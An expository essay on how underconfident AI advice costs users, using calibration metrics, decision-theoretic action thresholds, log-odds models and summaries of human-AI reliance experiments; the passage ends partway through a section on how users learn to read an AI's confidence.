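# What Users Lose When AI Advice Is Underconfident

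## What underconfident advice is and how it costs users

An AI adviser is underconfident when it states less confidence in its advice than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a woman filling in a tax return thinks a deduction doesn't apply to her, and she is right about 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions like this. She asks an AI, which says it is 60% sure that the deduction does apply. Because she is right more than 60% of the time, she keeps her answer. But this AI's answers are right 90% of the time when it says it is 60% sure, so she will probably overpay her tax.

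She reasoned well with what she knew. If the 60% had been accurate, she would have done better to keep her own answers. But the AI is right 90% of the time. Over 100 such questions, if her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, the two will disagree on about 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. She gets 70 right by keeping her own answers and would get 90 right by taking the AI's.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

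Stated confidence is the probability, label or wording with which an AI indicates how likely its advice is to be right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the advice is right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a calibrated forecaster who predicts a 60% chance of rain on a set of days, and it rains on 60% of them. An overconfident adviser states more confidence than its accuracy supports, and an underconfident one states less. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) explained underconfidence to participants using the example of an AI that claims 70% confidence but is right 90% of the time.

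Discrimination is a separate property: how well an adviser's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall. The table below shows an invented adviser that discriminates well but is still badly underconfident.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 60% | 30 | 27 | 90% |
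| 80% | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| Average 62% | 100 | 82 | 82% |

The adviser's average stated confidence is 62%, but it gets 82 of 100 answers right, a gap of 20 points. Its confidence is below its accuracy in every band, but 14 of its 18 mistakes are in the lowest confidence band. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 89% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers call this figure the AUROC.

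Anyone who knew the adviser's record could correct its underconfidence by relabelling 20% as 30%, 60% as 90% and 80% as 98%. The answers and their order would stay the same. Poor discrimination is much harder to fix. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), this kind of relabelling cut the average gap between the models' verbal confidence and their accuracy to between 0.005 and 0.032, but it could not raise the AUROC of that confidence, which was only 0.53 to 0.60. The extreme case is an adviser that attaches "82%" to all 100 answers in the table. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but doesn't help the user tell good answers from bad.

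When current models put a number on their confidence, they are more often overconfident than underconfident. Wang and colleagues sampled three small reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that the models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses and were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 came much closer in the same audit's "clean" condition, averaging roughly 92% confidence and 89% accuracy over 123 answers, though it was right on only 13 of the 20 answers where it stated a confidence in the 80s.

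An adviser's stated confidence doesn't by itself show whether the adviser is underconfident or overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7%, almost exactly the average in the table above, but settled 10.3% of them. Selecting problems by the model's own ratings tends to pick out ones it overrates, so the gap may be wider than on a random set. The model usually gave higher odds to the problems it went on to settle, so it had some ability to tell them apart from the rest, but its estimates were too high overall, while those in the table were too low.

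Training a model to hedge its wrong answers can easily make it underconfident, so that it hedges its right answers too.

### Two quantities and three forms

People use "confidence" to mean either the chance that a recommended answer is right or the probability of an event, so the same figure can mean opposite things. An AI that is 20% sure of its answer to a question with many possible answers is very unsure, but an AI that gives a 20% chance of rain is fairly confident that the day will be dry.

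For the probability of a yes-or-no event, underconfidence means staying too close to 50%, so an underconfident number can be too high or too low. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The 40% is too high and the 60% is too low, but both are underconfident. If each forecast is treated as an answer ("dry" or "rain"), the forecaster's confidence is below their accuracy in both groups, because they are 60% sure each time and right 80% of the time.

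Mixing up scales can produce underconfidence by itself. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents a benchmark that scores a model's prediction and its confidence in that prediction separately. For yes-or-no questions, a formula derives the reference confidence from human forecasts, and it converts a crowd's 100% certainty in the true outcome into 0.73. A model that reported ordinary probabilities would lose marks for saying 0.95 and being right, and one that learned to match the reference would never go above 0.73. The number is a reasonable index of how much the crowd knew, but it would be underconfident if a user read it as a probability.

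Users see confidence expressed as numbers, labels or hedged wording. Li and colleagues showed people a percentage beside a coloured bar. A label, such as "high confidence", gives a class rather than an exact figure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used classes of this kind for verbal confidence and compared the midpoint of each class with accuracy. Most people see hedged wording in ordinary use. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. It suggested "I think" or "It might be" for a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, and "I don't know" when there was no leading guess. The company replaced that version a year later, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

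Confidence is hardest to audit when it is expressed in words. "I think" has no fixed probability, so whether it is underconfident depends on how readers interpret it and how often the answers it qualifies are right.

### Four ways users pay

The most obvious cost is that users reject correct advice, as happened with the tax return. Li and colleagues call this disuse, and call following wrong advice misuse. Yuan and colleagues warn that accurate but underconfident predictions can also erode trust in the model. If that happens, users would start to reject even the answers whose confidence is stated accurately.

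Underconfident advice also makes users spend time on needless checks. A user who looks up any answer given with less than 85% confidence would look up all 100 of the adviser's answers in the table. If the same answers were labelled correctly, the user would look up only the 20 in the bottom band. At ten minutes each, the 80 extra checks take more than 13 hours and catch four mistakes. Someone with a great deal at stake might think that worthwhile, but this user had chosen not to check answers that reliable, and did so only because the labels were wrong.

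Needless precautions are easier to overlook because the user may well have believed the advice. Gopalan and Hu assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to being without one in the rain, so carrying it is the better choice when the chance of rain is above 10%. Suppose the true chance is 5% on each of 100 days, but the forecast is an underconfident 20%. The listener correctly believes that each day will probably be dry but still carries the umbrella, for an expected total loss of 9.5, compared with 4.5 for leaving it at home.

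Finally, underconfidence can lead an adviser to withhold right answers. Suppose a company sets the adviser in the table to abstain whenever its confidence is below 70%. It withholds 50 answers, 33 of them right. With correct confidence labels, it would have given the 30 answers in the middle band, so underconfidence deprives users of 27 right answers and spares them three wrong ones. Users can't see this loss because they never see the withheld answers.

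AI companies recognise that users lose something when a model doesn't answer. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It classed the reply "This question is too hard for me" to a competition mathematics problem as a violation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice", and counts failing to provide useful information among the direct costs. Neither document estimates how much users lose, and a ranking can't show how many hedged right answers it would take to outweigh one confident wrong answer.

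### Doubt, error and distrust

Much hedged advice is appropriately confident. If the adviser in the table labelled its bottom band 30%, its doubt would be warranted, and a user who ignored those answers would lose nothing. The 2025 Model Spec gives two examples involving MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a computer calculates from a text and that a language model can hardly work out without a tool. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may have memorised it. OpenAI wanted the model to give that hash without hedging, and treated "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" is not widely known, so the right reply was "I'm not sure", with a pointer to a suitable tool.

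A single case seldom settles whether doubt was warranted. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) presents one case as underconfidence, in which the model DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered a question about how to bring on a sneeze, but phrases like "not completely confident" and "I think" lowered its confidence score. The correct answer doesn't prove that the hedging was wrong, since six in ten answers that deserve 60% confidence are correct. The model's consistent answers over repeated samples do suggest underconfidence, but establishing it would take a record of many answers hedged in the same way.

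Underconfidence also differs from low accuracy. An adviser that is right 60% of the time and says so may be a poor adviser, but its users need better answers and would gain nothing from bolder wording. How confident a model is can also differ from how often it is right. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model could meet that standard by reporting an internal estimate of 60%, and still be underconfident because it is right 90% of the time. The same passage also asks for calibrated uncertainty, which requires confidence to match accuracy.

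Some users distrust advice even when it is given with the right confidence. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), there were 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People who had been least sure of themselves adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had been most sure. The link between self-confidence and rejecting the AI's answer held after controlling for whether the person and the AI were each right. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but it fits with an earlier result. As *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) recounts, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found in a study of 249 people that those who overestimate their own competence tend to discount AI recommendations they should have accepted. Relabelling the AI's answers wouldn't necessarily help such people,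 and their losses shouldn't be attributed to underconfident advice.

### User loss

To isolate the part that does belong there, hold everything else still. User loss is the fall in the value of a user's decisions compared with the same advice given at the confidence it warrants. The advice, the user and the stakes stay the same, and only the stated confidence changes:

user loss = value of decisions at warranted confidence − value of decisions at stated confidence

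In the tax example, the woman gets 90 of 100 answers right if the AI states 90% confidence, and 70 if it states 60%. If each wrong answer costs her $500, the user loss averages $100 per question. She would also get 70 right without any AI, so a study that compared her with an unaided taxpayer would find no harm. She would get 30 more right with a perfect adviser, but the AI itself is wrong on 10 of those, so changing how it states its confidence would not recover them.

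Hu and Wu define a closely related quantity, the gain in payoff from replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency. Their decision-maker takes every probability at face value and responds to it perfectly, so the loss can never fall below zero. Real users don't take every probability at face value or respond perfectly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a rational decision-maker on the same task as its benchmark and divides a real person's shortfall into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom and one from failing to tell good signals from bad. Stated confidence and the person's own habits can both affect each part, so the comparison has to keep the user fixed.

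*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which real users made better final decisions when an AI was presented as more confident than it was. We would expect this if users discount whatever an AI tells them, because overstating its confidence offsets the discount. It would hurt users who take the stated confidence literally.

Calibration error is not a reliable measure of what users lose. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. For the table above it is 0.20. It is also 0.20 for the rain forecaster who said 40% and 60% when the truth was 20% and 80%. Yet, as Hu and Wu show, someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is at least as likely as not makes the same choices under the corrected forecast and so loses nothing. The measure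 also doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so an adviser whose stated confidence was 20 points too high in every band would score 0.20 as well. Nor does it reflect what users learn. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants used only an underconfident AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right. With immediate feedback, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 88% in the last ten, while the AI's calibration never changed.

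Trust ratings fail for a different reason. The woman with the tax return turned down the AI's answer because she believed its 60%, so she could still have given it the highest trust rating. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, people with an underconfident AI reported about as much trust in it as people with a calibrated one, though its advice improved their accuracy by only about half as much.

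## What decision theory says is lost

We can use decision theory to measure user loss, as long as we know how much each kind of mistake harms the user. Calibration error and trust ratings don't measure this loss.

Suppose a homeowner finds a damp stain on her ceiling and asks an AI whether a pipe is leaking. If she calls a plumber and there is no leak, she wastes $100. If there is a leak and she ignores it, the damage costs her $900 more than fixing the leak right away would have.

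### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of a leak, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. Calling the plumber is a mistake only if there is no leak, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Calling is cheaper when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. For the homeowner it is 100 / 1,000, or 10%, so she should call a plumber at 15% even though there is probably no leak. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same formula and gives a similar case, in which refusing a large card payment is rational even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The costs can include things other than money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. Each cost has to measure how much worse the wrong action is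 than the right one in the same situation, so the homeowner's $900 leaves out the repair she would have to pay for anyway.

When a user takes the wrong action, the expected extra cost is (c_FP + c_FN) times the distance between p and the threshold. For the homeowner, this is $10 per percentage point. A needless call at a 9% risk costs her $10 on average, and one at a 1% risk costs her $90.

A user can use a calibrated probability directly in this rule. Gopalan and Hu explain that a user who has only a calibrated forecast should act on it as if it were the true probability, even if a better forecaster would have given a different number.

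The calculations here assume that the user knows both costs and takes the AI's number at face value, and that any evidence of her own is independent of the AI's. The assumption about costs is strong. If the homeowner can't tell whether a missed leak would cost her $400 or $900, her threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, and that uncertainty may matter more than a modest error in the AI's confidence.

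### Underconfidence at low and high thresholds

A simple model of underconfidence uses log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk has odds of 1/9. The log-odds are the logarithm of that number. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Suppose an AI always multiplies the log-odds it ought to state by the same factor a:

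stated log-odds = a × warranted log-odds

A value of a below 1 makes the AI underconfident by moving every probability towards 50%, and a value above 1 makes it overconfident by moving every probability towards 0% or 100%. With a = 0.5, the AI in effect states the square root of the odds, and with a = 2, it states their square.

Researchers often fit this relationship in reverse by predicting the actual frequency from the stated probability. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which studies prediction markets, a coefficient above 1 therefore means underconfidence. That model has a second term, which the simple version leaves out, for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

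If the homeowner trusts the AI, she calls a plumber whenever the stated probability is above 10%, or odds of 1/9. With a = 0.5, this happens whenever the true odds are above 1/81, a risk of about 1.2%, so she calls about every stain with a risk between 1.2% and 10% when she shouldn't. With a = 2, she calls only when the true odds are above 1/3, a risk of 25%, so she ignores stains with risks between 10% and 25% when she should call.

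Suppose the true risk is 5%. The underconfident AI states about 19%, so she calls, at an expected cost of $95. Doing nothing would have cost $45, so the user loss is $50. Now suppose the true risk is 20%. The overconfident AI states about 6%, so she does nothing, at an expected cost of $180. Calling would have cost $80, so the user loss is $100.

Overconfidence can cost more per stain in this example. It can lose up to $150, when the risk is just under 25%, while underconfidence can lose at most about $88, when the risk is just over 1.2%. The totals depend on how many stains fall into each range. Underconfidence about two stains at 5% costs as much as overconfidence about one at 20%, so if most stains are harmless, underconfidence could easily cost more overall.

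*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) works through a case of overconfidence in medical screening. A miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging a patient is a risk of one third. With accurate probabilities, using that threshold instead of 50% reduces expected loss by 17.4%. An overconfident model that triples the log-odds (a = 3) turns a 40% risk into 22.9%, which falls below the threshold, and the entire reduction is lost.

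When acting wrongly is the expensive mistake, the effects reverse. Suppose someone asks an AI whether an old folder is safe to delete, and deleting a folder they need would cost nine times as much as keeping a useless one. Their threshold for deleting is 90%. If the folder is useless with a probability of 95%, the underconfident AI states about 81% and the user keeps it. This table shows how high the true probability must be before a trusting user acts:

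| Action threshold | Underconfident AI (a = 0.5) | Calibrated AI | Overconfident AI (a = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 90% | 75% |

So the kind of mistake underconfidence causes depends on the stakes. It leads users to act needlessly when misses do more harm than false alarms, and to hold back when false alarms do more harm. A developer who knows only that a model is underconfident can't tell whether its users are doing too much or too little.

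At a threshold of 50%, underconfidence has no effect, because multiplying log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. Someone who relies on the AI alone and only wants the more likely answer loses nothing, however underconfident the AI is. This is why Hu and Wu's underconfident rain forecaster did not harm people with that threshold.

Many users can also check before they decide. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds for doctors choosing whether to withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. Suppose a doctor should test when the probability of disease is between 10% and 90%. If she trusts an AI with a = 0.5, she will test everyone whose actual probability is between 1.2% and 98.8%.

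The size of an error in a probability is a poor guide to the harm it does. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that an error that crosses the decision threshold changes the decision, while a larger one on the same side may not. The homeowner's underconfident AI overstates a 30% risk by nearly 10 percentage points, which is harmless because she should call anyway. It overstates a 1.5% risk by about the same amount, which leads her to call when she shouldn't and costs her $85.

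### Underconfident probabilities in a real system

Tests of a commercial model found something close to the 10% example. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, which returns probabilities for software to act on and doesn't write text. One task was to spot phishing emails, where a missed attack counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A filter should therefore flag any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev's top answer was right for about 98% of the emails, but its probabilities were so underconfident that nearly all the legitimate emails were above the threshold. A filter that acted on those probabilities flagged 498 of 500 emails.

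The best-fitting correction on this task divided Jev's log-odds by 0.21. If a were 0.21 throughout, the filter would flag any email whose true risk exceeded roughly one in 1.6 million.

Based on the penalties that Sharma and colleagues report, the filter made about 241 false alarms. Following Jev's top answers would have been as bad as 160 false alarms, or eight missed attacks. That difference is shaky, because in a larger run with 3,000 fresh emails the extra penalty came from a single email template. Their result for customer-support tickets is firmer. The penalty for ranking a ticket one level too low was twice the penalty for ranking it one level too high. Acting on Jev's probabilities led to a total penalty of 2,300 per 10,000 tickets, compared with 1,080 for following its top answers. Most of the tickets that changed level when the probabilities were used had already been at the right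 level.

But underconfident probabilities can be much better than none. Kev-4B, a smaller model in the same test, was also underconfident about the tickets, and its top answers were often wrong. Acting on its probabilities cut the cost from 8,980 to 5,000.

Underconfident advice can be worse than no advice, depending on which value it moves the probabilities towards. Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated patients whose stated risks were too moderate. Acting on those risks was never worse than the better of two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. Acting on overconfident risks sometimes was, at thresholds both above and below the disease rate. This favours caution, but the moderate risks in the simulation stayed close to the disease rate. Our AI moves everything towards 50%, so it overstates the risk on average when a problem is rare.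 *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* explains how overstated risks can make a model worse than never treating anyone if the threshold is above the disease rate. The homeowner is in that position if every stain has a 5% risk. Trusting the AI then costs her $95 per stain, compared with $45 if she never called a plumber.

### Users with evidence of their own

A 50% threshold protects only users who have no other information to rely on. The woman with the tax return also wanted the more likely answer, but she still ended up worse off.

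Call her answer A and the AI's answer B. She is 70% sure of A. The AI's answer deserves 90% confidence, but it states 60%. If the two answers were equally likely before anyone looked into the question, and her evidence is independent of the AI's, she can combine them by adding log-odds. Evidence for A counts as positive and evidence for B as negative:

- Her own evidence is worth ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85.
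- The AI's answer at its warranted 90% is worth −ln(0.9/0.1) = −2.20.
- The AI's answer at its stated 60% is worth −ln(0.6/0.4) = −0.41.

At the stated confidence the total is +0.44, so she thinks A has a 61% chance of being right and keeps it. At the warranted confidence the total is −1.35, so A's chance is only 21%. Switching to B would make her right 79% of the time, so each time she keeps A, she lowers her chance of being right by 59 percentage points. She and the AI disagree on about 34 of every 100 questions, so she gets 20 fewer right, the same number as before.

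An underconfident AI misleads her only when her own confidence in A is between the AI's stated 60% and its warranted 90%. If she were 55% sure of A, she would switch anyway, and if she were 95% sure, she would be right to stay with A. The loss is about 71 points for someone just over 60% sure and falls to zero at 90%.

She can lose even when the AI agrees with her. If both favour A, A is 95% likely to be right, but if she takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, she will estimate 78%. If she pays an accountant to check anything she is less than 90% sure of, she will pay for a check she doesn't need.

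Overconfidence hurts her too. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time but states 90%. When it disagrees with her, she switches to B even though A is still more likely to be right, at 61%. Each switch lowers her chance of being right by 22 points, so she loses about 10 right answers per 100 questions. This is half the loss from the underconfident AI, mainly because a less accurate AI should change her beliefs less. With other numbers, overconfidence could easily cause the larger loss.

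These figures depend heavily on the woman's evidence being independent of the AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) use a similar log-odds model for radiologists, and point out that a radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray may rely on the same features. Adding their log-odds would then count some of the evidence twice. If the AI had already taken account of everything the woman knew, B would have a 90% chance of being right and she would lose 80 points by keeping A. If she already knew everything the AI did, A would still have a 70% chance of being right and she would be right to keep it. Agarwal and colleagues find that, in practice, radiologists give AI predictions too little weight.

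Her own 70% might also be wrong, and an underconfident AI may help her become better calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. Those who practised with an underconfident AI that was 94% accurate were better calibrated when they later worked without it. People who practised with a well-calibrated version of the same AI did not improve. User loss leaves out this benefit because it covers only decisions made with the advice.

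### Losses that users can and can't undo

So far the user has taken the AI's number at face value. If the AI always understates its confidence in the same way, and she knows how, she can avoid the loss completely. The woman with the tax return would read "60%" as 90% and switch. The homeowner could double the AI's log-odds, a correction forecasters call extremising. Or she could leave the numbers alone and call a plumber only when the AI states a risk above 25%, which is what an AI with a = 0.5 states when the true risk is 10%. Elkan recommends moving the threshold this way for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme.

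The homeowner needs to know only which of the AI's stated numbers corresponds to her threshold, a true risk of 10%. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that if a score rises with the true risk and is accurate at the user's threshold, no relabelling can make it more useful.

Some real models are underconfident in a way that is almost this simple. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) tested a small open model that makes decisions about invoices, security alerts and similar work. Its confidence averaged 21 points below its accuracy, measured as agreement with another AI's labels, and was too low in every confidence band, although the documentation had described the risk as overconfidence. Nandakishore used half the test cases to fit a single correction, dividing the log-odds by 0.469, which undoes an a of 0.469. On the other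 half, this cut the calibration error from 0.204 to 0.037. A more flexible correction, which the study's preregistered rule selected, overfitted.

A correction that works on one task may fail on another. Sharma and colleagues found that Jev's confidence ranked its errors as well as any model's did on their main tasks, which makes it a good candidate for correction. But Jev was underconfident on most questions and overconfident on one that asked it to classify attempts to manipulate an AI. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tuned a confidence cut-off for Jev in English so that at least 95% of the answers that passed it would be right. The same cut-off met that target in only 8 of 51 other locales.

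Software teams can collect a few hundred labelled cases and check the AI's stated confidence against them. Someone asking a chatbot about a stain on the ceiling has no such record, so in practice she bears a loss she could in theory undo by correcting for the chatbot's underconfidence.

No record will help if the AI uses the same hedge for strong and weak warnings. Suppose it tells 100 homeowners that their stain is "possibly a leak". For 50 of them the true risk is 2%, and for the other 50 it is 30%. Even if they all know that "possibly" means 16% on average, their best option is to all call a plumber, at a total expected cost of $8,400. If the AI had told the two groups apart, only the high-risk homeowners would have called, and the total would have been $4,400. The homeowners can't avoid the extra $4,000 by reinterpreting "possibly", because the word doesn't show which group they are in.

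The statistician David Blackwell gave a general test for this kind of difference, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* applies it to people's judgments. If one set of calibrated probabilities is a more spread-out version of another with the same average, it is at least as good for every decision. Separate statements of 2% and 30% are a spread-out version of 16%, so no user could be worse off with them. If every probability is moved towards 50% by a fixed formula, a user who knows the formula loses nothing, because they can reverse it.

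Coarse wording does no harm if one of its boundaries falls at the reader's decision threshold. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists marked probabilities on a slider with standard verbal labels, where "highly unlikely" covered risks below 10% and "very unlikely" covered 10% to 30%. A doctor with a threshold of 10% could act on those labels alone and lose nothing. With a threshold of 20%, she would need to distinguish "very unlikely" patients at 12% from those at 28%, which she couldn't do from the label.

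## Experiments that change stated confidence and keep accuracy fixed

Researchers can measure user loss in real people by giving several groups the same advice and changing only the AI's stated confidence. Li and colleagues did this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Each of 126 participants named the city in a photograph, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. They practised on 10 photographs and then judged 30 more, without being told which answers were right.

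The AI got 70% of the photographs right in every group, while people working alone got about 65% right. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

| Average stated confidence | Adoption rate | Disuse rate | Misuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 83.3% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 73.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
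| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 73.2% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

The last column compares people's final answers with their first ones. Underconfidence removed 45% of the gain people got from calibrated advice, and overconfidence removed 39%. Those losses are too close to say which was worse, and the estimates are rough because each group had only 42 people. The 95% confidence interval for the loss from underconfidence runs from 2.1 to 8.7 points, or about a sixth to nearly three-quarters of the gain.

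The 57% adoption rate and the 73% disuse rate can both be correct if adoption covers only the photographs where the person and the AI first disagreed, while disuse covers every photograph the AI got right, including those where the person already agreed and had nothing to change. If so, people using the calibrated AI switched to a right answer on about 5.7 of the 30 photographs and to a wrong one on about 2.5. People using the underconfident AI switched to a right answer on 3.5 and to a wrong one on 2.7.

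So underconfidence led each person to miss about two right answers, and they didn't follow fewer wrong ones. This is a little surprising, since people who follow an AI less often should also follow fewer of its mistakes, but it may be chance, as each person saw only nine wrong answers. As one would expect, people with the overconfident AI switched to right answers about as often as those with the calibrated AI, but they switched to wrong ones on 3.7 photographs.

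After the practice round, most people in both groups with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident.

### Why a warning didn't help

If users lose out because they take the AI's confidence literally, telling them not to might help. Li and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 126 new people. Before the practice round, each person read whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, with an example to explain the term. After each practice photograph, people learned whether they had been right, and at the end of the round they learned how accurate they and the AI had been.

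After the warning, 76% of the people with the underconfident AI described it correctly. But its advice improved their accuracy by only 7.0 points, compared with 12.5 for people with the calibrated AI. They still lost 44% of the gain to underconfidence, almost the same share as before.

One reason is that people who were warned that the AI was underconfident trusted it less, even though the warning meant that the AI was more accurate than its stated confidence implied. They rated their trust in its predictions at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for people who used the same AI without the warning. Li and colleagues suggest that we judge computers by the rules we use for each other, and that a colleague who lacks confidence can seem to lack skill.

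People warned that the AI was underconfident and people warned that it was overconfident adopted its answers at nearly the same rate, 44.9% and 46.1%, although the first warning should have led people to follow the AI more and the second to follow it less. Both groups behaved as if they had heard only that the AI's confidence was unreliable. For the overconfident AI, the warning reduced misuse from 41.3% to 31.6% but raised disuse from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed.

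Another problem was that the warning gave the direction of the error but not its size, and the example on the screen described a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 10. People could hardly have learned the size from practice, because the AI got seven photographs in ten right, only one more than an AI calibrated at 60% should get.

We don't know whether a more precise warning would have worked. Li and colleagues didn't test one that gave people a correction they could apply, such as "When this AI gives 60% confidence, it is right 70% of the time."

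### Right answers with low confidence

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (AAAI 2026). They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label describing the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI was right on half the puzzles, compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study.

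The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 points on puzzles that Fregosi and colleagues classed as calibrated, and by 2 points on those they classed as miscalibrated. The confidence interval for the 2-point gain includes zero.

People were especially reluctant to accept right answers that came with low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues looked at cases where someone started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one. They calculated an index that is above 1 when people rejected such advice more often than they took it. The index was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident.

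The opposite mistake was less common. When people started with the right answer and the AI offered a wrong one with high confidence, they kept their own answer more often than they gave it up (a similar index was 0.46).

The gap between 20 points and 2 can't be attributed to miscalibration alone, because the experiment also changed discrimination, meaning how well the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The "calibrated" puzzles paired high confidence with right answers and low confidence with wrong ones, and the "miscalibrated" puzzles did the reverse.

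Users can learn to correct for an ordinary underconfident adviser, because the answers it is more confident in are still more likely to be right. They couldn't have corrected for the AI in the puzzles, because its confidence label matched whether its answer was right on eight puzzles and didn't on seven, so "high" and "low" meant almost nothing over the whole session. A single right answer given with low confidence also doesn't show miscalibration.

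The comparison between right answers labelled "high" and right answers labelled "low" comes closer to our question. But everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so no puzzle appeared with both labels. If people felt sure of a wrong answer on the puzzles where the right answer was labelled "low", they would have rejected the advice more often whatever the label. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that question difficulty may have affected their results, and recommend a random order in future.

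People also rated how useful each piece of advice was, from 1 to 4. Calibrated advice scored 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09. Stated confidence made a bigger difference, with high-confidence advice scoring 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. A company that relied on such ratings would learn to make its AI sound confident, but much less about whether that confidence was warranted.

### Learning to read an underconfident AI

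Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn what the AI's confidence meant, but Li and Steyvers gave 200 people that chance. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's answer about which colour was more common and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. They got immediate feedback and earned one cent for each correct judgment. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

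The AI was right half the time. In the underconfident group, its stated confidence was typically about 50% when it was right and about 12% when it was wrong, so the best rule was to believe any answer given with more than roughly 25% confidence. People in this group improved from 62% to 88%. By the end they did as well as people with the standard AI, who went from 62% to 86%, and people with the overconfident AI, who went from 55% to 87%.

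Li and Steyvers explain this with a model that extends the log-odds formula from the previous section. It supposes that people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy:

log-odds of estimated accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is how far someone trusts the AI whatever it states, and w is how much they respond to differences in its confidence. After each trial, the model compares the estimate with what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each parameter then moves by a fraction of the error:

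change in b = learning rate × (outcome − estimated accuracy)

change in w = learning rate × (outcome − estimated accuracy) × log-odds of stated confidence

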